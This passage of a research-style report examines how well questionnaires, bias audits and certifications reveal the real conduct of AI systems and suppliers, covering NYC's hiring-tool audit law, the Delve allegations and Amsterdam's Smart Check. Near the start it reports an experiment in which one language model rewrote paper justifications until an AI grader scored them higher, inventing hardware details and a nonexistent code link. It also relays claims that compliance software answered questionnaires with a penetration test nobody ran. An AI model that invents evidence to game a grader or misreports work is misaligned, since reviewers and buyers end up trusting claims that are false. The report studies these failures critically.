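- **Changes to answers.** In 22 cases the authors changed at least one answer, usually only one.
- **Changes to justifications.** In 39 cases they changed at least one justification, and 35 of those authors changed more than six.
- **Length.** More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before.

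Longer justifications were not necessarily empty, since some authors planned to add missing details to the paper itself, as the conference wanted. But in the survey, 14 authors said they would improve their justifications, while only six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing.

Grades improved slightly when authors rewrote their justifications, rising in 13% of cases and falling in 5%. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, grades rose in 7% of cases and fell in 12%. Some of those grade changes may reflect edits to the paper, but the assistant could also grade the same material differently the second time. A supplier allowed several attempts could get a better grade through that inconsistency alone.

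Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could deliberately manipulate the assistant's grades. Over three rounds, they had a second language model rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. Average grades rose on 14 of the 15 items. The assistant gave full marks to material that the second model had invented, including a description of computer hardware that the paper never mentioned and a link to code that did not exist.

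The result is worrying for questionnaires because the assistant could have checked the hardware description against the paper and noticed that it was missing there, a kind of check that a questionnaire grader usually can't make. The assistant could not have caught the false link this way because it did not open links.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably catch more contradictions between a remark and an attached document. A better model helps much less when there is no document to compare, and suppliers can use better models too. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of Valid-AI-ted, although it would be simple to run. The Alliance could fill in questionnaires for fictional companies with invented controls and report how many earned a badge.

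### Answers drafted by AI

Suppliers can also have a language model write the remarks. No published study appears to have measured how many do so, or whether the resulting answers are less accurate. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that by January 2024, authors had used language models to significantly change 17.5% of computer science abstracts on a major research site. Filling in a long security form is more tedious than writing an abstract, so the share among suppliers could easily be higher by now.

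A detailed remark used to be modest evidence that someone had looked into the matter. The compliance officer would probably have had to speak to the people who ran the bank's bias test before writing a full paragraph about it. A drafting tool can produce the same paragraph from the bank's policy library. If the policy requires a test before every release and the team skipped it, the tool may still describe the test in convincing detail. Nobody at the bank would have lied, and the officer who approved the text might have no reason to doubt it.

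The effect of using AI to write remarks depends on what the tool can read. If it can read the test records as well as the policies, it could be more accurate than an officer who has never used the model, and it might flag that the latest release has no report. A buyer should therefore care less about whether AI wrote a remark than about which records it came from and who checked it.

Teachers have a similar problem with students' written work. *Beyond Static Scoring* (2025) proposes a system that scores an answer automatically, then asks the student follow-up questions to check that they understand the answer. A pilot study offers preliminary evidence that instructors see the system as useful and fair, but it does not show that the system can identify students who did not do the work.

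A buyer could borrow the idea by choosing a few remarks and asking about them in a call. The bank could ask which groups the last test covered, what it found, and what the team changed as a result. The head of model validation should be able to answer without much preparation. Written follow-up questions are a weaker check because the supplier can pass them to the same drafting tool.

### What makes a remark checkable

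The bank's original remark was "Fairness testing forms part of our model validation process." It could describe a thorough test, a token test or a policy that nobody follows. A better remark would be: "Validation report 14, dated 3 March 2026, covers version 4.2 of the loan model and compares approvals and mistaken refusals by sex, age and ethnic group. The head of model validation is responsible for it."

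The second remark contains four details that a reader can check:

| Detail | What the reader can do with it | What it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Named document | Ask for that report and no other | A policy or project plan offered in place of a test |
| Date | Compare it with the release date | A test that is out of date or still to come |
| Scope | Compare the version, products and groups with those in use | A token test, or a control that covers only some systems |
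| Owner | Question the person or company responsible | A control that everyone assumes somebody else operates |

Many of the problems Pape and colleagues found come from missing details. A date would distinguish a control that already works from one that starts next year, and a stated scope would show when a control covers only some systems. Naming an owner would show which controls a provider operates and which it leaves to Amazon. The form can have a separate box for each detail, so that the writer doesn't have to guess what the reader needs. Suppliers should not lose points for admitting a limit, or they will describe it as vaguely as they can.

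A checkable remark can still be false. The invented link in the NeurIPS trial looked like a proper reference, and the assistant gave it full marks because no step in the process opened it. But a buyer can find out in a few minutes that a report does not exist, and doesn't have to ask for every report. If a supplier names 50 documents and has invented ten of them, a buyer who asks for five at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one invented document. Asking for ten raises the chance to 92%.

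Sampling is less effective when the report is real but the test was poor, as with the bank's token test. To catch this, the buyer needs someone who will read the report and knows what a bias test should contain.

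## Published bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires employers to publish the results of bias tests on their hiring software, whereas a buyer usually has to ask for such results. Since the city began enforcing this law in July 2023, researchers have collected the published audits, and state auditors have evaluated the city's enforcement.

### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, but only if the result is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrules a conclusion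 reached in another way. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives an example of overruling in its slides, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Recruiters choose ten applicants to interview, and software then removes those it rates a poor fit.

The condition about weight gives employers a lot of discretion over whether the law applies. Suppose the bank with the loan-scoring model also buys software to score job applicants' CVs. If the score counts for 40% of the decision, and a written test and a recruiter's rating count for 30% each, the law covers the software. If the bank changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer covers it, even though the software and the applicants haven't changed.

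An employer that uses a covered tool must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

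The audit is a calculation, but an employer's compliance depends on yes/no facts, such as whether the summary is on its website. On DCWP's complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city invites the public to report employers for failures of this kind, including using a tool without making sure it had the required audit.

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 whatever the audit finds. In one example in the city's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women score above the median only a third as often as the highest-scoring groups. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and the department that enforces Local Law 144 refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

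The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor, as factories did under the ordinary system in Gujarat.

### How the ratio works

The main result of each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

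Most readers compare the ratio with 0.8. Under a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". This is a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.7 is a reason to investigate, not proof that an employer broke the law. Legality also depends on whether the screening method measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that this protection remains in the Civil Rights Act, although the Trump administration is attacking it. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the protection.

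Now suppose that the bank receives applications from 1,000 White and 400 Black candidates, and interviews everyone whose CV score is above its cut-off. It interviews 200 of the White candidates and 56 of the Black candidates. The rates are 20% and 14%, so the impact ratio for Black candidates is 0.70. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Yet the bank could publish a much better figure:

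| Calculation | White candidates | Black candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own cut-off, with complete records | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 56 of 400 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled with other employers | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 296 of 1,600 (18.5%) | 0.93 |
| Race missing for 80 rejected Black candidates | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 56 of 320 (17.5%) | 0.88 |
| Median score used as the cut-off | 516 of 1,000 (51.6%) | 184 of 400 (46%) | 0.89 |

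In the second row, the vendor has combined the bank's records with those of other employers, where both groups advanced at the same rate. The city allows this if the bank contributes its own data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. In the third row, 80 of the Black candidates whom the bank rejected had not stated their race, so the auditor left them out. The published summary must give the number of applicants whose race is unknown, but it need not show how they might change the result.

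The last row shows the calculation the city requires when the software only gives scores. The gap is wide at the cutoff the bank uses, which is about the top 18% of candidates, but much narrower when the audit compares the top half with the bottom half. All three calculations could comply with the city's rule.

The ratio can also exaggerate a disparity, particularly in small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include this one. This avoids some false alarms but reduces scrutiny of the smallest groups.

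### Searching 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

An employer without a posted audit may still be following the law, so Wright and colleagues do not conclude that most employers were breaking it. The employer may not use hiring software at all, or may have decided that the software doesn't influence hiring decisions enough for the law to apply. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It may also have seen the results and decided not to publish them. Only the employer knows which explanation is right, and the law provides no formal way to challenge its decision about whether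 it is covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The city's inventory of its own AI tools has a similar gap.

Employers also have financial reasons not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum penalty for non-compliance is $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish one. Employers in New York can avoid publishing without making anything up, unlike a supplier that falsely answers yes to a questionnaire. They can decide that the audit requirement doesn't apply to them, much as a company might mark an awkward questionnaire item N/A.

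This choice affects which ratios the public sees. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all published ratios were above 0.8, and suggest that employers' discretion may be one reason. Suppose that 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 with higher ratios publish their audits but only 10 of the other 50 do, 20% of published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all audits.

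### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest collection of these audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The team spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites because the city keeps no public collection. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

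The audit reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but that figure includes products the law doesn't cover, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how many audits are missing.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than 0.8 times a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

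The 53% figure is compatible with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because the two studies count different things. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports in the earlier study contained 386 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. That leaves about 15 low ratios across 13 reports, or more than one per report on average. An audit under the city's rule can contain 23 ratios, so an employer can truthfully say that almost all of its ratios were above 0.8 even when a critic is right that its tool fell below the benchmark.

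Some of the low ratios could be due to chance. If an unbiased tool selects half of all applicants, a group of 20 has about a 13% chance of a selection rate below 40%. Its ratio would then be below 0.8 even if the comparison group's rate was exactly 50%. With 23 ratios in an audit, one low ratio for a small group is weak evidence of bias. A low ratio for a group of several hundred applicants would be much more worrying.

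### Missing people and borrowed data

Missing demographic records were the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the ones the auditor could include.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. Suppose that a tool assessed *n* applicants known to belong to a group and selected *s* of them, and that *x* other applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

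s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's rate gives a range for the impact ratio. In the bank's third calculation, *n* is 320, *s* is 56 and *x* is 80, so the selection rate could be anywhere from 14% to 34%. The published ratio of 0.88 would become a range from 0.70 to 1.70. The lower end is the true figure in this example, but a reader of the audit could not know that.

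Among the audits that disclosed how many records were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under these assumptions. The assumptions are extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and Gerchick and colleagues present the limits only as a demonstration. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often less certain than it looks, but they are not estimates of how many tools are biased.

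Readers also often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real hiring, but the auditor could pool the records of several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The city's rule allows employers to share an audit, so this is not necessarily a violation, but four reports that repeat one analysis provide much less evidence than four separate tests.

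Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the city allows when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Some of this test data could reveal almost nothing about the tool. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with a large enough sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real applicants.

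Even basic details were often missing. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the type of job in 62% of the audits, or the date when the employer first used the tool in 86%, although the law requires that date. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when a very small group had the highest rate.

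Some companies made strong claims based on this evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the audit's public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law doesn't define a pass, so auditors can set their own criteria, and job seekers may mistake a pass for the city's approval.

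### What auditors describe

Eleven auditors produced the reports in the collection, and more than half came from Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI. BABL AI's criterion audit adds requirements to the city's minimum. The auditors depend heavily on what employers and vendors give them.

Groves and colleagues interviewed audit providers about the law. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors reported difficulty getting the data they felt they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that employers acting in bad faith could choose favourable data, or follow the wording while defeating its purpose. These are the auditors' perceptions, and the summary does not give figures for how many employers did either. Auditors also benefit financially from rules that require more auditing. Even so, their concerns fit the published reports, which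 varied widely in their choice of data and comparison groups.

The access problem stems partly from whom the city can regulate. Employers have to commission the audits, but most rent the software from a vendor. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings. An auditor can still calculate a ratio from a list of applicants and results, but can't easily find out why the ratio is low or how to raise it.

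### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. As in the Gujarat rechecks, two sets of officials reviewed the same material. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

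*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits under the law and wrote a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their employer has a stake in how strictly the city reviews them.

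Nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations, and one company may account for several, so half the companies did not necessarily break the law. Still, the figure shows that reviewers can reach very different conclusions from the same published audits. The Comptroller's auditors blamed the city's procedures, since the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had complied. The review covered only companies that had published something, so it can't show how many others should have.

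The city mostly waits for complaints, and it receives few. A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two in two years. The number may be low partly because complaints did not reach the department that handles them. When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants may also not know that software rejected them, or that the employer should have posted an audit. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

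The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Among other things, it agreed to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult technical experts, and use interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The first two refusals leave the city dependent on complaints that it has reason to think are not reaching it.

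### What the city has done since

The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department also has a larger budget and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its early focus includes algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could include the bias audit law.

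The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees. The study could produce useful information about hiring by city agencies, but the law does not change what private employers must audit or publish.

No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public. More inspectors could catch more missing or outdated audits, but the city would probably have to change its rule to make the ratios more informative. For the bank, the most useful change would be to report results at the cut-off it actually uses. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such a change, along with a public registry of audits, a version number for each tool, and a range of possible ratios wherever demographic data are missing.

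### From a low ratio to a case of discrimination

A published ratio below 0.8 can justify asking an employer for its own figures for each job, calculated at the cut-off it uses. Neither study of published audits matched the audits to later complaints, settlements or rulings, so it is unknown whether low ratios predict findings of discrimination. Matching them would be difficult because a complaint usually concerns one employer and one job, while many audits pool several employers and don't name the job. Discrimination claims also go to different agencies from the one that enforces the audit law.

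Employers sometimes replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which removes the earlier evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. A researcher who wanted to compare the audits' ratios with later complaints would need the audit in force when each complainant applied, as well as information about employers that had no complaints.

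The audits would not show some kinds of discrimination, because the city requires results only for sex, race and ethnicity. In what Wright and colleagues call the first case of algorithmic hiring bias, an employer settled with the EEOC in 2023 after its system had automatically rejected all older applicants. An employer in New York could use a system with the same fault and still publish an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group in its audit.

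## Case reports from systems in use

Journalists, customers and public auditors have also looked closely at a few systems in use. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a clean audit guarantees safety, and can show how a failure got past the people meant to catch it.

A case can't show how often this happens because, like an incident database, it leaves out the systems that did no harm.

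### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar documents. Its two founders dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build the company, which was soon valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

The main accusations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous Substack post. The author, who claims to work for a company that had used Delve, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking. The evidence comes mostly from a spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports, which Delve had accidentally left public.

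DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. That is 99.8% of the reports, but the match covers only one sentence and doesn't mean the reports were 99.8% identical. Many companies use such software, and a shared template could innocently produce the same sentence.

The files included 259 Type II reports, which require an auditor to test whether controls worked over a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same tests and the same conclusions. Each time, the auditor could not test certain controls because no security incident had occurred, no key role had changed and no customer had left. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

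It is unlikely that all of this is true. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for the post's three-month period, the chance that all 259 would do so would be about two in a million. If each company's chance were 99%, the chance for all 259 would be 7%.

Some clients' draft reports contained the auditor's verdict before the clients had supplied a signature or a description of their company. One client had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but its report had the same tests and conclusions as the others.

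Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. Delve says it gives auditors access to the evidence and gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then "independently test controls" and issue the final report. It adds that the auditors supply the templates, that overlap is normal when many companies adopt the same controls, and that customers can choose their own auditor.

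Templates can easily explain identical descriptions of controls, but they can explain identical results only if those results were placeholders for the auditors to replace. DeepDelver replies that the final reports had the same text as the drafts, and gives two clients as examples. The text could also match because an auditor tested the controls and agreed with the draft. The auditors' working papers would help show whether this happened, because an auditor who had tested how quickly a client closed former employees' accounts would have a list of names and dates.

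The post also says that when buyers sent the author's company their own security questionnaires, Delve's software answered about 70% of the questions, partly by drawing on policies the company had adopted but did not follow. The software reported a 200-hour penetration test, or simulated attack, that nobody had carried out. Delve later cited the same 70% as evidence that its AI works. Both sides could be right about the figure, since software can quickly fill in a form from inaccurate policies.

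DeepDelver says some buyers never opened the company's SOC 2 report. Others asked for the penetration test report or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several sales because it could not satisfy them. This is one anonymous person's account, but it fits the advice to ask suppliers for specific documents, since the buyers who did so found a problem that an auditor's signed report had not revealed.

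### What has happened to Delve since

The Tech reported in April 2026 that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had dropped the company. By then, Delve had offered its customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests, according to TechInformed.

The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has said it will act against members if it finds that auditors broke professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review, in which accountants check the work of other firms. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* notes that a new firm can sell audits for some time before its first review. Lema is a vendor writing on its own blog, but the gap follows from the timing rules it describes. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that the AICPA has also told peer reviewers to look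 for risks in SOC 2 work. This could catch auditors who sign whatever they receive, if reviewers examine the working papers as well as the finished reports.

A class action in Texas names Delve as a defendant. The complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. DeepDelver's count of SOC 2 reports is also 494, so the complaint's figure probably isn't independent confirmation. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

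### Breaches at companies certified through Delve

The Texas case began with an attack on LiteLLM, widely used open-source software for AI applications. In late March 2026, attackers obtained its developers' publishing credentials and released two versions containing malware that stole passwords and access keys. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, and many systems downloaded them automatically.

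LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. The case clearly shows that a certified company can suffer a serious breach, but it is much weaker evidence that a better audit would have prevented this one. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) notes that SOC 2 should cover a company's policies on the outside software it depends on, but that malware can still get in. The malware apparently got into LiteLLM through such a dependency, according to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. An honest auditor might have found that too many people or programs could publish a new version, but might equally have found sensible rules that the attackers got around.

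The certificate could also have done harm by persuading customers to trust LiteLLM. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was one of the companies affected. The attackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data, including identity documents and recorded interviews. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but the Texas plaintiffs allege that LiteLLM displayed its certificates to users such as Mercor as a sign of strong security. To show that the certificates influenced Mercor, the plaintiffs would need evidence that someone there considered them before using the software, because developers often install free software without asking for certificates.

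LiteLLM's maker has since said it will seek new certificates through a different company. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission that the old ones were inadequate, but it is weak evidence, because a company in the news for using Delve would have good commercial reasons to switch even if its controls were sound.

A second AI company certified through Delve, Context AI, disclosed a security incident, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. Two incidents don't establish a pattern, because Delve claims more than 1,700 customers. At the 9.6% yearly rate of cyber events in Marsh McLennan's insurance data, about 160 of them would have one each year. Delve's customers may be quite unlike Marsh McLennan's, but some would have had breaches in 2026 however good their audits were.

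### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Delve's critics say that nobody did the work behind the paperwork, but Amsterdam did a great deal of such work on Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to avoid bias, because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

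*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry for the model in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register, lists assessments of data protection, human rights, the impact of AI and information security. The city also used an ethics guide and a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, excluding gender and ethnic background, and a type of algorithm whose workings staff could inspect. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. Amsterdam could have answered yes to almost every question on most questionnaires, including whether it had consulted the people affected.

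The city also tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces these tests using results that the city supplied. These are the figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
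| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The choice is defensible, but equal results on the second measure would leave a gap on the third. The second figure is the third multiplied by the share of applications that are sound, and that share works out at 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. As long as those shares differ, a model that makes mistakes can't have equal results on both measures.

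A buyer who reads "we tested for bias and found none" needs to know which measure the supplier used, because reducing bias by one definition can increase it by another. Lighthouse Reports argues that it always does, but a more accurate model could reduce bias by several definitions at once.

### What the live pilot found

The city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

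The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applications from people with a Western nationality that had merited investigation and to applications from other people that had not, and less weight to the rest. In tests, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

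By the standards of the bank in earlier examples, this was a thorough test. The city had examined real applications, found a serious problem, corrected it and tested again. In the summer of 2023 it began to use the corrected model on all new applications, and the results were quite different:

- **Nationality.** The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original problem.
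- **Sex.** Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.
- **Workload.** The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted fewer.
- **Accuracy.** Investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

In late November 2023, the city announced that it would abandon the project.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was therefore too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted about three months. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%, the city would need about 3,200 applicants of each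 sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The figures also depend on the city's cooperation. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The tests did not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results. The city seems unlikely to have invented the figures, though, because they made its own project look bad and largely matched its internal reports.

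Amsterdam's process was still unfair after the city stopped the pilot. In the city's earlier comparison, caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men. The model and the caseworkers might both fail a strict standard of fairness, and a city that tests only its software would never learn this about its staff.

The public Algorithm Register would mislead someone who read nothing else about the model. Its entry lists the model as "out of use" but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. These claims may have fairly summarized the tests before the pilot, but nobody replaced them after the pilot provided better evidence. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it abandoned the model,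 and the entry doesn't give the pilot's results.

### The same kind of list in an auditor's hands

The framework that Amsterdam consulted was designed for auditors and comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the central government. In 2022, the court used it to examine nine algorithms that public bodies relied on. Its questions cover governance, data and models, privacy, information security and ethics, much like those in many self-assessments. The court found that several of the nine algorithms did not meet all of the basic requirements.

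Question lists worked better here than in most of the cases above, largely because the Court's auditors could require the agency to produce the documents behind an answer and could interview both the people who built the algorithm and those who used it. If a manager described a yearly bias test that the data team had never heard of, the auditors might notice the discrepancy.

The auditors were also independent of the agencies, which did not choose them or pay their fees. Under Gujarat's ordinary system, factories chose and paid their own auditors. The Court also published its findings.

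The Dutch audit dealt mainly with controls, so it is good evidence that outsiders with access can find missing controls. It does not show that the algorithms with better controls did less harm.

### A catalogue that links questions to evidence

Since then, the Dutch auditors have helped the UK's National Audit Office and the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany and Norway produce an AI auditing catalogue and a helper tool. The catalogue turns the risks of an AI system into checklist items for each stage of its life, from governance and data, through testing before release, to changes and live operation. The helper tool lists the controls auditors should expect for each area of risk and helps them collect the evidence.

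For the bank with the loan-scoring model, a chain of this kind might look like this:

| Step | Before release | In live use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model rejects good applicants from one group too often | A change in applicants or software brings the problem back |
| Question | Did the bank test the version it released? | Does the bank check the model's actual decisions? |
| Control | No release without an approved test report | Monthly comparison by group, with a limit that triggers a review |
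| Evidence | The report, with its version number and date | The last three comparisons and a record of what staff did about them |

The second column matters more for a case like Smart Check. Amsterdam could have produced excellent evidence for the first column, but the problem would have shown up only in the live results.

The NAO also offers the catalogue to the public bodies it audits, partly so that they can "avoid surprises at audit". A department that reads the questions early may install a missing control while that is still cheap, or it may do little more than prepare a tidy folder of documents for the auditors. An auditor can make the second response harder by choosing which month's records to see instead of accepting the department's examples. There appears to be no published evidence yet on whether the catalogue makes audits more accurate or systems safer.

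### When someone looked at the running system

The cases differ most in when somebody compared the paperwork with what was happening in practice:

| Case | What the paperwork covered | When someone looked at the system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delve's clients | Security controls | Disputed: before the final report, according to Delve; in many cases never, according to DeepDelver |
| LiteLLM | Security controls | The breach prompted a forensic investigation |
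| Smart Check | Impact assessments and bias tests | During a live pilot, before the city adopted the model permanently |
| The nine Dutch algorithms | Controls in five areas | While public bodies were using them, though the auditors mostly examined controls |

Amsterdam checked its system early enough to stop, but the pilot's mistakes still harmed real applicants. A city could reduce this harm by first running the model alongside its caseworkers without acting on the flags. Staff would then investigate a random sample of applications, including some that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged, to see how many problems each missed.

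The bank would have more difficulty because it seldom learns whether someone it rejected would have repaid the loan. Amsterdam could tell that a flag was wrong because staff investigated the application. The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and compare how many in each group repay. Some of these loans would go unpaid and the test would take a year or more, so few banks are likely to do it unless a regulator or a large customer asks for the results.
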